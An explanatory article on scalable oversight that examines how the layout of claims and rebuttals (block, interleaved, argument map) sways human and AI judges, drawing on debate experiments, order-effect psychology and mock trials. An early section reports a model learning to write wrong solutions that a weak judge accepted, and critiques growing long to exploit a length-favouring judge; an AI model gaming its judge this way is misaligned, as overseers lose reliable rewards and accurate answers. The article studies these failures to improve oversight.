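# How the layout of claims and rebuttals affects the verdicts of people and models who oversee AI

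## The ways to lay out claims and rebuttals for a judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot easily check. Many proposed methods give the supervisor arguments to read. For example, one AI model answers a question, another writes a critique saying what is wrong with the answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads both and gives a verdict. The layout is the order of these statements on the page, which ones appear side by side, and whether anything marks which statement responds to which. Few studies have varied the layout alone, so most of the evidence about it comes from experiments that also changed something else.

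### Why a judge reads arguments at all

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. Tasks are harder still to supervise when the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second model could point out a flaw, but its objection may be wrong, in which case someone has to explain why, and that explanation may be challenged in turn.

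Developers often train a model by rewarding it according to a judge model's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker, fixed judge. When the judge read only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the model also wrote critiques of its own solutions and the judge read those too, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. This worked only with a word limit on the critiques. In early runs without one, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every case, because the judge favoured long text.

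### Debate and consultancy

In the simplest version of the debate game, two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues leave to be tested by experiment.

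"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the objection would have chosen Alaska because of a passport problem that could be solved.

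A transcript of this kind follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both agents play well, that path can stand in for the whole tree, because each agent picks the attack that hurts the other most. In an idealised version from complexity theory, let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on a question q after a claim x and an objection y. The formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) then means that some claim survives every possible objection. Each further round lets the judge settle a wider class of questions, and with polynomially many rounds a judge limited to quick computations can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem assumes perfect play. In a small test, Irving and colleagues used a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random.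 When two opposed agents chose the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

Layout hardly matters in the original debate game, because each statement is short and answers the one before it. It matters when debaters write paragraphs that make several points at once, as language models do.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a person rates a model that may be misleading them. They doubled the adviser's length limit so that judges had as much text per round as in a debate. On questions about stories they had not read, judges were right 84% of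 the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each person's verdict before and after the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use is more like consultancy than debate, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

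Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, however. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) note that the comparison is between a judge who always hears both sides and one who hears only the wrong side half the time. The comparison also doesn't test layout, because it changes whether there are any opposing arguments.

### Four choices that are easy to mix up

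| Choice | Options | Does it change the words? |
|---|---|---|
| What each debater sees while writing | Sequential or simultaneous turns | Yes |
| How the finished text is grouped | Block or interleaved layout | No |
| Who comes first and last | Either side | No, if the text stays fixed |
| Whether links between statements are visible | Plain text, cross-references or an argument map | Only by adding labels |

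The turn rule determines what each debater can read before writing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compare two such rules in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Under simultaneous turns, both debaters see only the earlier rounds when they write. Under sequential turns, the second debater also sees what the first has just written, and so can rebut the first debater's final argument without facing a reply. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two rules. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker.

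The finished text can group claims and rebuttals in two ways. A block layout presents all of one side's material, then all of the other's. An interleaved layout alternates between the sides, ideally with each rebuttal directly after the claim it answers. Debate transcripts usually don't achieve this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses a typical format, with a heading for each round and debater A's argument above debater B's. This format interleaves whole speeches, each of which can make and answer several points. When the debaters write their turns simultaneously, the first round contains no rebuttals, so opening arguments go unanswered until at least the second round. An editor would have to split up the speeches to put each rebuttal directly after its claim.

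One debater's text also has to appear first on the page, even when both debaters wrote at the same time. To cancel out the advantage this gives, researchers can swap the order of the same two texts or run a new debate with the roles reversed. Only swapping the order isolates the effect of position, because a new debate also changes the arguments. Kenton and colleagues ran new debates with the roles reversed in 2024.

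Of these choices, debate experiments use visible links between statements least often. The links can be short notes, such as "answers objection 2", or they can form an argument map, which is a diagram or tree showing which claims support or attack which others.

The word "sequential" is ambiguous. In papers on AI debate, it usually means that one debater sees the other's statement before writing their own. In research on presentation, it describes the order of reading, either one side's whole case before the other's or one item at a time. An experiment can be sequential in one sense but not the other. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and their later turns sequentially, but the judge always received both speeches of a round together. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive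 Biases*, had participants read a debate turn by turn and mark each turn as read before moving on, which is a rule about reading. It is clearer to use "sequential turns" for the writing rule and "block layout" for grouping each side's case together.

### One dispute in three layouts

Suppose a library asks an AI model whether its reading room floor can hold new steel shelving. The model says yes and gives two reasons. A second model objects to each reason, and the first model replies to each objection. Both columns below contain the same six invented statements, arranged differently.

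| Position | Block layout | Interleaved layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 1: The floor can carry 700 kg per square metre, and full shelves weigh 600. | Claim 1: The floor can carry 700 kg per square metre, and full shelves weigh 600. |
| 2 | Claim 2: The shelves will stand against the walls, where the floor is strongest. | Objection 1: That rating dates from before builders cut a stairwell through the floor. |
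| 3 | Reply 1: An engineer tested the floor after that work and confirmed the rating. | Reply 1: An engineer tested the floor after that work and confirmed the rating. |
| 4 | Reply 2: Those two rows are half height and weigh half as much. | Claim 2: The shelves will stand against the walls, where the floor is strongest. |
| 5 | Objection 1: That rating dates from before builders cut a stairwell through the floor. | Objection 2: The plan puts two of the eight rows in the middle of the room. |
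| 6 | Objection 2: The plan puts two of the eight rows in the middle of the room. | Reply 2: Those two rows are half height and weigh half as much. |

As an indented map, the same dispute looks like this:

- Answer: The floor will hold the shelves.
  - Claim 1, supporting the answer: The floor can carry 700 kg per square metre, and full shelves weigh 600.
    - Objection 1, attacking claim 1: That rating dates from before builders cut a stairwell through the floor.
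      - Reply 1, attacking objection 1: An engineer tested the floor after that work and confirmed the rating.
  - Claim 2, supporting the answer: The shelves will stand against the walls, where the floor is strongest.
    - Objection 2, attacking claim 2: The plan puts two of the eight rows in the middle of the room.
      - Reply 2, attacking objection 2: Those two rows are half height and weigh half as much.

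In the block layout, the reader meets "that work" and "those two rows" before learning what they refer to. By the end of position 4, the reader has to keep two claims and two replies in mind and cannot finish weighing any of them, because each objection comes four places after its claim. In a dispute with ten claims, the reader would have to keep twenty statements in mind.

The obvious fix is to print all the claims, then all the objections, then all the replies. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study includes a debate format that goes from solution to critique to rebuttal. Every answer now comes after the statement it answers, but with two claims it comes two places later, and the reader still has four open statements after the objections.

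The interleaved layout never leaves more than two statements open, a claim and the objection to it. After the reply, the reader can forget the wording and remember only a result, such as "claim 1 stands". With ten claims, the reader would still have at most two open statements at a time, plus a growing list of results. In the original debate paper, Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements of a long debate. They show that such a judge is still powerful in theory, though they suspect that real people would make more mistakes this way. Three consecutive statements can contain a whole thread in the interleaved column, but in the block column they never include both a claim and its objection.

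The map has the same reading order as the interleaved layout but adds links, so the reader can look up what a reply answers instead of remembering it. However, the reader must learn the notation, and an objection that damages both claims has no single natural place. This map also doesn't show whether the answer needs both claims or would hold with only one.

An experiment that compares a map with a block layout therefore changes both the grouping and the visible links. Comparing the map with plain interleaved text would isolate the links. All these counts are for a judge who reads once from top to bottom. A person who scrolls back, or a model with the full text in its context, may need to hold much less in memory.

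### Four measures of a good verdict

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a known answer. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems or detective stories, and hope that the results carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the order of the same material changes. It is easy to measure because it needs no known answer, but it does need a control, since a model may change its verdict on a second run even when the order stays the same. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small judge models twice on 100 pairs of responses in the same order and saw no changes. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) instead uses "flip rate" for changes across repeated identical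 trials, which this control rules out.

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches their accuracy. Verdicts given with 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten. One common measure groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Another, the Brier score, averages the squared error of the stated probabilities. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. This rule deducts far more for confident mistakes, since a judge who gives the correct answer 90% loses 0.15 points and one who gives it 10% loses 3.32.

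Judge models can be far more confident than their accuracy justifies. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked three judge models to spot false statements in general prose without any reference text. The models agreed with the human labels 54% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet their average confidence was above 90%.

The remaining measure asks whether honesty pays. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call it the agent score difference:

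ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an agent argues for that one instead. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, a modest reward for honesty. The probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate conversations.

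The measure detects a failure that accuracy misses. If a judge believes whatever the model says and the model happens to be right 90% of the time, the judge is 90% accurate. But the model would have scored just as well by lying, so the score difference is zero. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, both answers have an advocate whichever side an agent takes, so the measure gives the same information as the judge's own score.

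### Fewer flips without more accuracy

A layout that makes verdicts steadier may not make them more accurate. If a judge sees 100 disputes in both orders, with two possible verdicts for each, a verdict that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it counts as half a correct verdict on average. Accuracy is therefore the share of disputes the judge gets right in both orders plus half the flip rate. The three layouts below are invented.

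| Layout | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70% |
| Y | 65 | 25 | 10 | 70% |
| Z | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65% |

Moving from X to Y removes two thirds of the verdict flips. Half of the twenty newly stable verdicts are right, so accuracy doesn't change. Under Z, most of the newly stable verdicts are wrong, so the judge becomes more consistent but less accurate.

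Making a model's answers less dependent on order may do little for their accuracy. In multiple-choice tests of language models, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found that combining a model's answers from an order and its reverse made the result change less often with order, partly by fixing the model on the same wrong option. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, on items sensitive to order, replacing one scheme for averaging over orders with another cut a judge model's flips from 23.5% to 19.7% but raised its accuracy by only 0.06 points. Even removing the effect of order altogether may improve accuracy only slightly. When Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities of JEV, a commercial judge model, over both orders of each pair, accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.7%.

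The two measures are still connected. With two options, the flip rate can be at most twice the error rate, so a judge who is right 95% of the time can flip on at most 10% of cases. Ok and colleagues also found that more accurate models flip much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across 41 models and 12 benchmarks. That correlation mostly reflects differences between stronger and weaker models, so a layout that makes a particular judge flip less may not make it more accurate.

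An interleaved layout could also have a lower flip rate than a block layout simply because reversing it changes the order much less. Reversing the block version of the library dispute puts both objections before everything they object to. In the interleaved version, each objection has to follow its claim, so the only sensible reversal is to put the thread about the walls before the thread about the floor's rating.

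## What theories of judgement predict about order and grouping

An ideal judge would reach the same verdict whatever the order of the statements. The standard model of such a judge follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest with odds, where a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Each statement multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing that statement if the answer is right divided by the probability of hearing it if the answer is wrong. If the odds start at 1 to 1, two statements with a ratio of 7/3 and two with a ratio of 3/7 bring them back to 1 to 1 in any order, because the order of the factors doesn't change a product.

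The product of the likelihood ratios is the same in every order, even when the statements depend on one another. If an objection changes what a reply is worth, the judge uses the reply's ratio given the objection. In the library dispute, a Bayesian judge who read about the engineer's test before hearing of any stairwell would work out the test's value after learning about the stairwell.

This guarantee covers only material that keeps its meaning when rearranged. A rebuttal has no meaning without its claim. If moving a rebuttal leaves the reader unable to tell which claim it answers, the move has changed the material as well as the order, and even an ideal judge may reach a different verdict.

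Many people come close to the ideal when the evidence has no such links. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had participants use four abstract signals to guess which of two states was true, and varied the position of the one signal that conflicted with the rest. Only a quarter to a third of participants let the order affect their final belief. These participants overreacted when the conflicting signal came last, with beliefs 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when it came earlier.

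### When the order of speaking changes the words

In a live debate, the debaters choose what the judge hears. Glazer and Rubinstein work through a small case in *Debates and Decisions* (2000). Five facts each favour one of two answers, and the right answer is the one most of them favour. The debaters know all five and can't lie, but the judge has time to hear only two. Across the 32 possible combinations of facts, the judge's best rule gives the wrong answer in three if one debater speaks and the other replies, four if a single debater presents both facts, and five if the two debaters speak simultaneously.

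Replies help because the judge can learn from what the second debater didn't say. In one of the best rules for a debate over five facts, a first speaker who cites fact 1 loses only if the second answers with fact 2. Any other answer suggests that fact 2 also favours the first speaker. The same fact can therefore win as a reply to one claim and lose as a reply to another, even though all five carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein found a similar intuition among 58 students, who were asked how to answer an opponent who had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's television. They could cite either Wednesday's report or Thursday's, and about 69% thought Wednesday's was the better answer.

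A judge must know which statement answered which to draw such inferences, so a layout that hides the pairing deprives the judge of evidence. The advantage of sequential turns in this model may not carry over to debates between language models, where Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the turn rules.

Speaking order affects strategy in other ways. Chen and Olszewski conclude in *Effective Persuasion* that, under certain assumptions about what the debaters want, the first speaker should open with weaker arguments, and the second should answer weak arguments with weak ones and strong arguments with strong ones. So reversing the speaking order in a finished transcript may produce a debate that two good debaters would never have had.

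A judge may also take the speaker's motives into account. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, asked 723 people to judge whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each showed the participant one. A six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer" is weak evidence for that side. Two thirds of participants expected contestants to show their best stick, and for them such weak evidence counted against the contestant who showed it. Their average rating was 34.7 on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant. The other participants averaged 50.1. A weak reply can hurt a debater in the same way, but only if the judge notices which claim it was meant to answer.

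### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known theory of order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a judge holds a current belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it as each item arrives. Barnett and colleagues give the version for judging whether a single claim is true:

new belief = old belief + w × s

Here s is the strength of the item, from −1 to 1. The weight w is the distance left to travel: 1 minus the old belief for a favourable item, and the old belief itself for an unfavourable one. With strengths of 0.4 and −0.4, a favourable item moves the belief 40% of the way to 1 and an unfavourable item moves it 40% of the way to 0. A judge who starts at 0.5 and reads two items for each side ends in a different place in each order:

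| Order | After item 1 | After item 2 | After item 3 | After item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, pro, con, con | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Con, con, pro, pro | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pro, con, pro, con | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Con, pro, con, pro | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

A Bayesian judge whose belief also rose from 0.5 to 0.70 on the first favourable item would end at 0.50 in all four rows. The model differs from this judge because, the higher the current belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. In the model, an unfavourable item lowers the belief by 0.20 from the starting point but by 0.33 after two favourable items. The side that speaks last in a block layout therefore starts when the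 belief most favours its opponent, which is when its items have the largest effect.

Alternation roughly halves the advantage of going last, cutting the gap between the two orders from 0.41 to 0.22. The layouts differ more in longer disputes. With n items on each side, the gap is (1 − 0.6ⁿ)² in a block layout and 0.25 × (1 − 0.6²ⁿ) in an alternating layout. The layouts are identical with one item per side, but with ten the gap is 0.99 in blocks and 0.25 in alternation, so a judge who reads in blocks ends almost certain that the last side is right.

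A smaller gap doesn't always mean fewer flips. If the judge decides for whichever side is above 0.5, the verdict in every dispute in the table still flips when the order is reversed. Alternation prevents a flip only when one side is clearly stronger. Suppose each favourable item moves the belief 70% of the way to 1, while each unfavourable item still moves it 40% of the way to 0. In blocks, the belief ends at 0.34 if the unfavourable items come last and 0.93 if the favourable items do. With alternation, it ends at 0.51 or 0.84, so the stronger side wins in either order.

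These sums assume that the judge adjusts after every statement. A judge who reads a claim and its objection together might instead weigh them against each other and adjust once. Two equally strong items would then cancel, leaving the belief at 0.5 in either order. The equation does not determine whether a judge adjusts after each statement or after each pair, so interleaving could halve the effect or remove it.

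For short, simple tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted a recency effect when people judge after each item and a primacy effect when they judge once at the end. For complex tasks, they predicted recency in both cases. Qiao and Lagnado explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that holding many items in mind for a single judgement is hard, so people fall back on adjusting a running belief even when nobody asks for one.

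Experiments with auditors fit this prediction. In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel found that with two conflicting items, order mattered only when auditors judged step by step. With four, it mattered in both modes. When all items pointed the same way, order made no significant difference, as the equation implies. A follow-up, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), reports recency even after training meant to help people with the task. Qiao and Lagnado's mock criminal case had eight items and should have counted as complex, but they found recency only with step-by-step judgements.

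The model also assumes that a judge carries forward only their current belief. Sarnoff tested this by comparing how people responded to a new signal after building up a belief from several earlier ones with how the same people responded when told to start from that number. Under the model, the new signal should have had the same effect in both cases. Beliefs formed in sequence were as much as 15 percentage points more extreme, and participants seemed to be considering all the signals so far. If judges of arguments do the same, the model will overstate how much of the early material they lose.

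Recency can also arise without a contrast effect. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* tests an account in which people follow Bayes' rule but give too little weight to what they believed before the latest item. If each step keeps 80% of the earlier log odds, the first of four items ends up with about half the weight of the last. For the four items above, this rule produces a gap of 0.27 when they are grouped in blocks and 0.14 when they alternate. The prediction that alternation halves the effect therefore doesn't depend on Hogarth and Einhorn's equation.

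### Early stories that bend later evidence

Coherence theories of reasoning predict the opposite bias. They hold that the judge's emerging conclusion changes how strong the items seem, whereas the belief-adjustment model gives each item a fixed strength that the judge could assess separately.

The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon tested this with a complicated legal case in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999). College students rated their agreement with individual arguments before they saw the case, and again after reaching a verdict. Their ratings shifted towards the verdict they chose, mostly before they had committed to it. Holyoak and Simon saw the shift as part of making the decision, because students who were only justifying a verdict would have changed their ratings after reaching it.

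The underlying idea is that beliefs form a network. According to *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence*, pieces of evidence that agree excite one another and pieces that conflict inhibit one another until the network settles. In the library dispute, a judge who has come to trust the floor may find the engineer's test more convincing and the stairwell less worrying, though neither statement bears directly on where the shelves will stand. Simon (2004) argues in *A Third View of the Black Box* that this process inflates support for the chosen decision. If so, judges should end up surer than the evidence warrants, even if order makes no difference on average.

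A primacy effect follows if early material gives one side a lead. Mock jurors bend new evidence towards the verdict they currently favour, and *Diverging Decisions?* reports that they do so more when they are confident. A primacy effect is also more likely when the evidence is ambiguous. Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, suggest that this is because fitting a new item to a first impression takes less effort than revising the impression. In their example, readers judged a restaurant with a short menu more kindly after learning that it used only fresh ingredients. But when an item plainly contradicts the first impression, Linne and colleagues expect readers to see the item as more opposed to that impression than they otherwise would. An objection that comes second may therefore lose force if it is vague and gain force if it is blunt.

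Alternating the two sides' items doesn't necessarily weaken this kind of primacy. If the Bayesian judge from the start of the section gives half weight to any item against the side currently ahead, the same four items leave the judge at 0.70 when the first is favourable and 0.30 when it is unfavourable, in both block and alternating layouts. Alternation weakens primacy only if the discount grows with the lead, because a block layout lets the first side build its full lead before the other side begins. *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning*, a scholarly blog post from Cultural Cognition, describes a bias that grows in this way, starting from fairly even-handed reading.

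Under the related story model, interleaving claims and rebuttals may even do harm. As *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* summarises the model, jurors fit the evidence into a causal story and pick the verdict that matches it best. A block layout lets each side tell its story without interruption. Breaking the story into disputed points could make it harder to see how the pieces fit together, which matters more when the case depends on a chain of events than when it rests on separate points that the judge can check one by one.

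### Memory and attention

A judge may also go wrong by forgetting a claim or failing to connect it with its rebuttal. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* notes that people tend to remember the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle. They may also pay less attention as they go on, or stop reading. A judge who stops halfway through a block layout has read only one side, while a judge who stops halfway through an interleaved layout has read both sides of half the points.

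Readers find it harder to connect an objection to its claim when more statements separate the two. Suppose, for illustration, that each intervening statement gives a reader a 10% chance of losing track of a claim. In a block layout with ten claims and ten replies before the first objection, nineteen statements separate each claim from its objection, so the reader would still have the claim in mind only 14% of the time. If the objection came directly after the claim, there would be no intervening statements to cause this loss.

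Researchers on learning call a similar problem the split-attention effect. Someone who has to combine information from two places, such as a diagram and a separate list of labels, has less effort left for understanding because they must search and match. Moving the labels onto the diagram removes the search. By analogy, printing a rebuttal beside its claim should let the judge put more effort into deciding whether the rebuttal works. The analogy is plausible, but textbook learners don't have to choose between two people who may be misleading them.

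An argument map should help for the same reason if it contains the full statements. If the boxes hold only short labels, the reader has to look up the text elsewhere, which creates a new split between the map and the text. Long objections could make a fully worded map hard to take in, so designers probably have to find the best amount of text by testing.

### Observations that would separate the theories

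| Account | Block layout | Interleaved layout | Argument map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian judge | Same verdict in any order | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Belief adjustment | Favours the last side, more so in long disputes | Favours the last side less | Depends on the path the reader takes |
| Coherence | Favours an early leader, with too much confidence | May reduce the early lead, but breaks up stories | No firm prediction |
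| Memory and attention | Readers miss or misread rebuttals | Readers connect rebuttals more often | Helps if the text is on the map and the notation is easy |

The Bayesian row assumes that the reader can recover every link in every layout. The entry for belief adjustment and maps is vague because the equation needs a sequence, and a map can be read in many orders. Someone who reads an indented map from top to bottom follows an interleaved order, while someone who first looks at every claim supporting the answer follows something close to a block order. Formal methods that calculate a claim's strength from an argument graph don't have this problem because they don't use reading order.

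Swapping the order of the two sides without changing their words would show which bias is stronger. A gain for the side presented last would support belief adjustment, and a gain for the side presented first would support coherence. An average effect near zero would be harder to interpret, because recency in some judges could cancel out primacy in others. To check for this, the experimenter would need each judge to decide several disputes.

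A second test would have judges rate each statement alone beforehand and again after the verdict. Coherence theory predicts that the ratings will shift towards the winning side, while the belief-adjustment model doesn't require any shift.

An experimenter could isolate the value of pairing by keeping the sides alternating but putting each objection after the wrong claim. In the library dispute, the objection about the stairwell would follow the claim about the walls, and the objection about the middle of the room would follow the claim about the floor's rating. If the objections keep the same strength, the belief-adjustment model predicts the same final belief as with correct pairing, while memory and attention accounts predict more mistakes. If adding a note such as "answers claim 1" removed most of those mistakes, that would suggest that people had trouble finding the right claim, since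 the order of the sides would not have changed.

### Why the theories may not fit AI judges

Psychologists built these theories to explain human judgement. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency in complex tasks because people have limited memory and save effort by keeping a running belief. A language model normally has the whole text available when it writes its verdict, so that reason doesn't apply. It also doesn't have to form a belief after each item unless the prompt requires it.

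Order can still matter to such a model for other reasons. Most language models process text from left to right, so the model's internal representation of a reply can't include an objection that appears later, and the model has to connect the two when it processes the later words. It may also have learned expectations from training about who usually speaks last or which answer usually wins, which neither memory load nor a human wish for a coherent story would explain.

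The equations could still describe how a judge model behaves. A researcher could test this by asking the model for a probability after each statement and checking whether the numbers follow Hogarth and Einhorn's rule. This test would be cleaner than one with people, because the model can judge the same dispute in every order without remembering earlier attempts. But asking for a probability after each statement may create a recency effect, as it did for Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors, so the researcher would also need runs in which the model gives only a final verdict.

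## Mock trials with evidence grouped by side or alternated

In federal criminal trials in the United States, the prosecution makes its closing argument, the defence responds, and the prosecution then rebuts the defence. German law gives the last word to the defendant instead. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports two online mock trials that tested whether this difference could affect verdicts. They are the closest human test of evidence grouped by side against evidence that alternates between sides. Participants in each study all read the same evidence, and differed only in the order they read it and whether they gave a provisional verdict halfway through.

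### One theft case in two orders

The case is a modified version of the one Holyoak and Simon used to study coherence. A building firm accuses an employee, Hans H., of stealing €5,200 from its safe. In the table, P marks evidence for the prosecution, D evidence for the defence, and N evidence that both sides tried to use.

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| P1 | Eight people, including Hans, could use the safe, which somebody last opened at 19:14. |
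| P2 | A technician saw someone rush out of the accounts office at about 19:15 and was "at least 99%" certain it was Hans. |
| P3 | Hans has a conviction for an attempted break-in at the age of 18. |
| P4 | At 19:17 a camera filmed a white car leaving, of the same make as Hans's and rare in the area. |
| P5 | Hans paid off a bank loan of €4,870 the day after the money disappeared. |
| D1 | A manager saw Hans at a school at 20:00, in different clothes. The drive takes 45 to 50 minutes. |
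| D2 | Hans has a family, and his boss had treated him well. |
| D3 | Hans says he repaid the loan with cash that his sister-in-law owed him. |
| N1 | A colleague describes Hans as hard-working but sometimes grumpy. |
| N2 | Hans's boss had refused his expenses and withdrawn a promised promotion. |

Each P or D item ended with a sentence from the side it helped, explaining what it showed. The first study compared these orders:

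| Layout | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Block | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 | N1, D1, D2, D3, N2 |
| Interleaved | P1, D1, P2, D2, P3 | N1, P4, P5, D3, N2 |

In a 2×2 design, the 221 participants saw the evidence in one of two orders and either did or didn't give a provisional verdict after the fifth item. They saw each item once and couldn't go back. At the end they gave a verdict, under an American instruction to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt, and estimated the probability that Hans had taken the money.

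Reading all the prosecution's evidence first made participants less inclined to think Hans guilty. Among those who gave no provisional verdict, the average estimate of the chance that he was guilty was 52% in the block layout and 64% in the interleaved one. The fitted model's coefficients imply that guilty verdicts rose from about 27% in the block layout to 37% in the interleaved one. Across all 221 participants, the difference in estimates was statistically significant (p = 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if order made no difference), but the difference in verdicts was not (p = 0.21).

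This looks like a recency effect, but something peculiar to the interleaved order could also have caused it. Engel and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 332 participants and a 3×2 design that added a block layout with the defence first. They also split each N item into a prosecution part and a defence part, so that the first half of a block layout could contain only one side's material.

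| | Prosecution block first | Interleaved | Defence block first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards guilty halfway | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| Final estimate of the probability of guilt | 53% | 60% | 64% |
| Final guilty verdicts | 33% | 45% | 58% |
| Final guilty verdicts when nobody asked for a provisional one | 28% | 41% | 55% |

The top three rows are the model's predictions for participants who gave a provisional verdict. The bottom row follows from the coefficients of another regression in the same paper.

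The side whose evidence came last did better, and the interleaved layout produced results in between. With all participants pooled, verdicts differed significantly between the two block layouts (p = 0.0002). Verdicts under the interleaved layout differed significantly from those under the defence-first block (p = 0.03), but not from those under the prosecution-first block (p = 0.07). Probability estimates under the interleaved layout differed significantly only from those under the prosecution-first block. Engel and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these results, although the effects in the two studies had the same direction and a similar size.

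The belief-adjustment model predicts this ranking of the three layouts. The results also gave some support to coherence theory. Before the trial, participants rated similar evidence in unrelated everyday stories, such as a witness who was 99% certain which man had left flowers on a colleague's desk. After the verdict, they rated the evidence against Hans. Their ratings had shifted towards the verdict they chose by about half a point on an 11-point scale. The shift was about the same in every order, so interleaving changed which verdict people reached but didn't reduce their tendency to reinterpret the evidence to fit it.

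### Why the middle was not the most accurate place

Engel and colleagues put the probability of Hans's guilt, given all the evidence, above 99.9%. If so, "guilty" was the right verdict, and the defence-first block produced it most often, followed by interleaving. They presumably took numbers such as the technician's 99% certainty at face value, but real eyewitnesses can be confident and wrong. If Hans were innocent, the prosecution-first block would have been the most accurate layout, and interleaving would still have come second.

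A judge's supervisor can't choose the block order that favours the truth without already knowing the answer, so it is fairer to compare interleaving with a block layout in which a coin toss decides which side goes first. In the second study, that layout would have produced guilty verdicts 45% of the time among participants who gave a provisional verdict, the same as interleaving. Among the other participants, it would have produced them 42% of the time, compared with 41% for interleaving. In this case, interleaving did not improve average accuracy.

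Interleaving may still have made verdicts less dependent on order. The 25-point gap between the two block layouts implies that at least a quarter of verdicts would flip if the same people could judge the case afresh in both orders. Neither study provides a matching figure for interleaving, because neither compared prosecution-first interleaving with defence-first interleaving. The experiment shows that verdicts under interleaving fall between those under the two block layouts, but not how much they depend on which side starts.

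### Facts are easier to rearrange than rebuttals

Most of the evidence items about Hans are separate facts. The school sighting makes his guilt less likely, but it doesn't explain away the car or the conviction. Only D3 directly answers another item, the loan repayment in P5. In the first study, D3 came right after P5 in the interleaved order, while three other items separated them in the block order. One such rebuttal among ten items is too little to show whether it helps to put rebuttals right after the claims they answer.

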